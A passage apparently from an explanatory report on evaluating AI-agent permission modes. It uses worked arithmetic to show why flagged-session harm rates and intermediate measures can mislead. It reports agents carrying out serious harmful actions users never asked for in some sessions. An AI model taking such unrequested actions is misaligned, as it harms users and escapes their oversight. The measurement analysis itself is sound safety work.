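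Developers can make harm easier to count by looking only at suspicious sessions, but the harm rate among those sessions depends partly on how many the system flags. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Suppose each setting had 63 harmful sessions in every 100,000, and the system flagged all of them. If it flagged 1,000 sessions in total with manual approval and 2,625 in auto mode, the percentages would match Anthropic's even though the two settings were equally safe. To rule this out, we would need to know how often the system flagged sessions in each setting. Users also chose their own setting, so the gap could reflect differences between the users rather than an effect of the setting.

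So a trial has to rely mostly on intermediate measures, such as task difficulty, the time users spend reading requests, and their responses to planted dangers. The developer also needs to know how these measures relate to actual harm, which it can estimate by pooling incidents from all its users over a year or more. If a session on a hard task is three times as likely to cause a serious incident as any other session, raising the share of hard tasks from 20% to 24% would increase incidents by about 6% (1.48 ÷ 1.40). If the trial found 20% more incidents, most of the increase would have to come from something else, such as users checking the agent's work less carefully.
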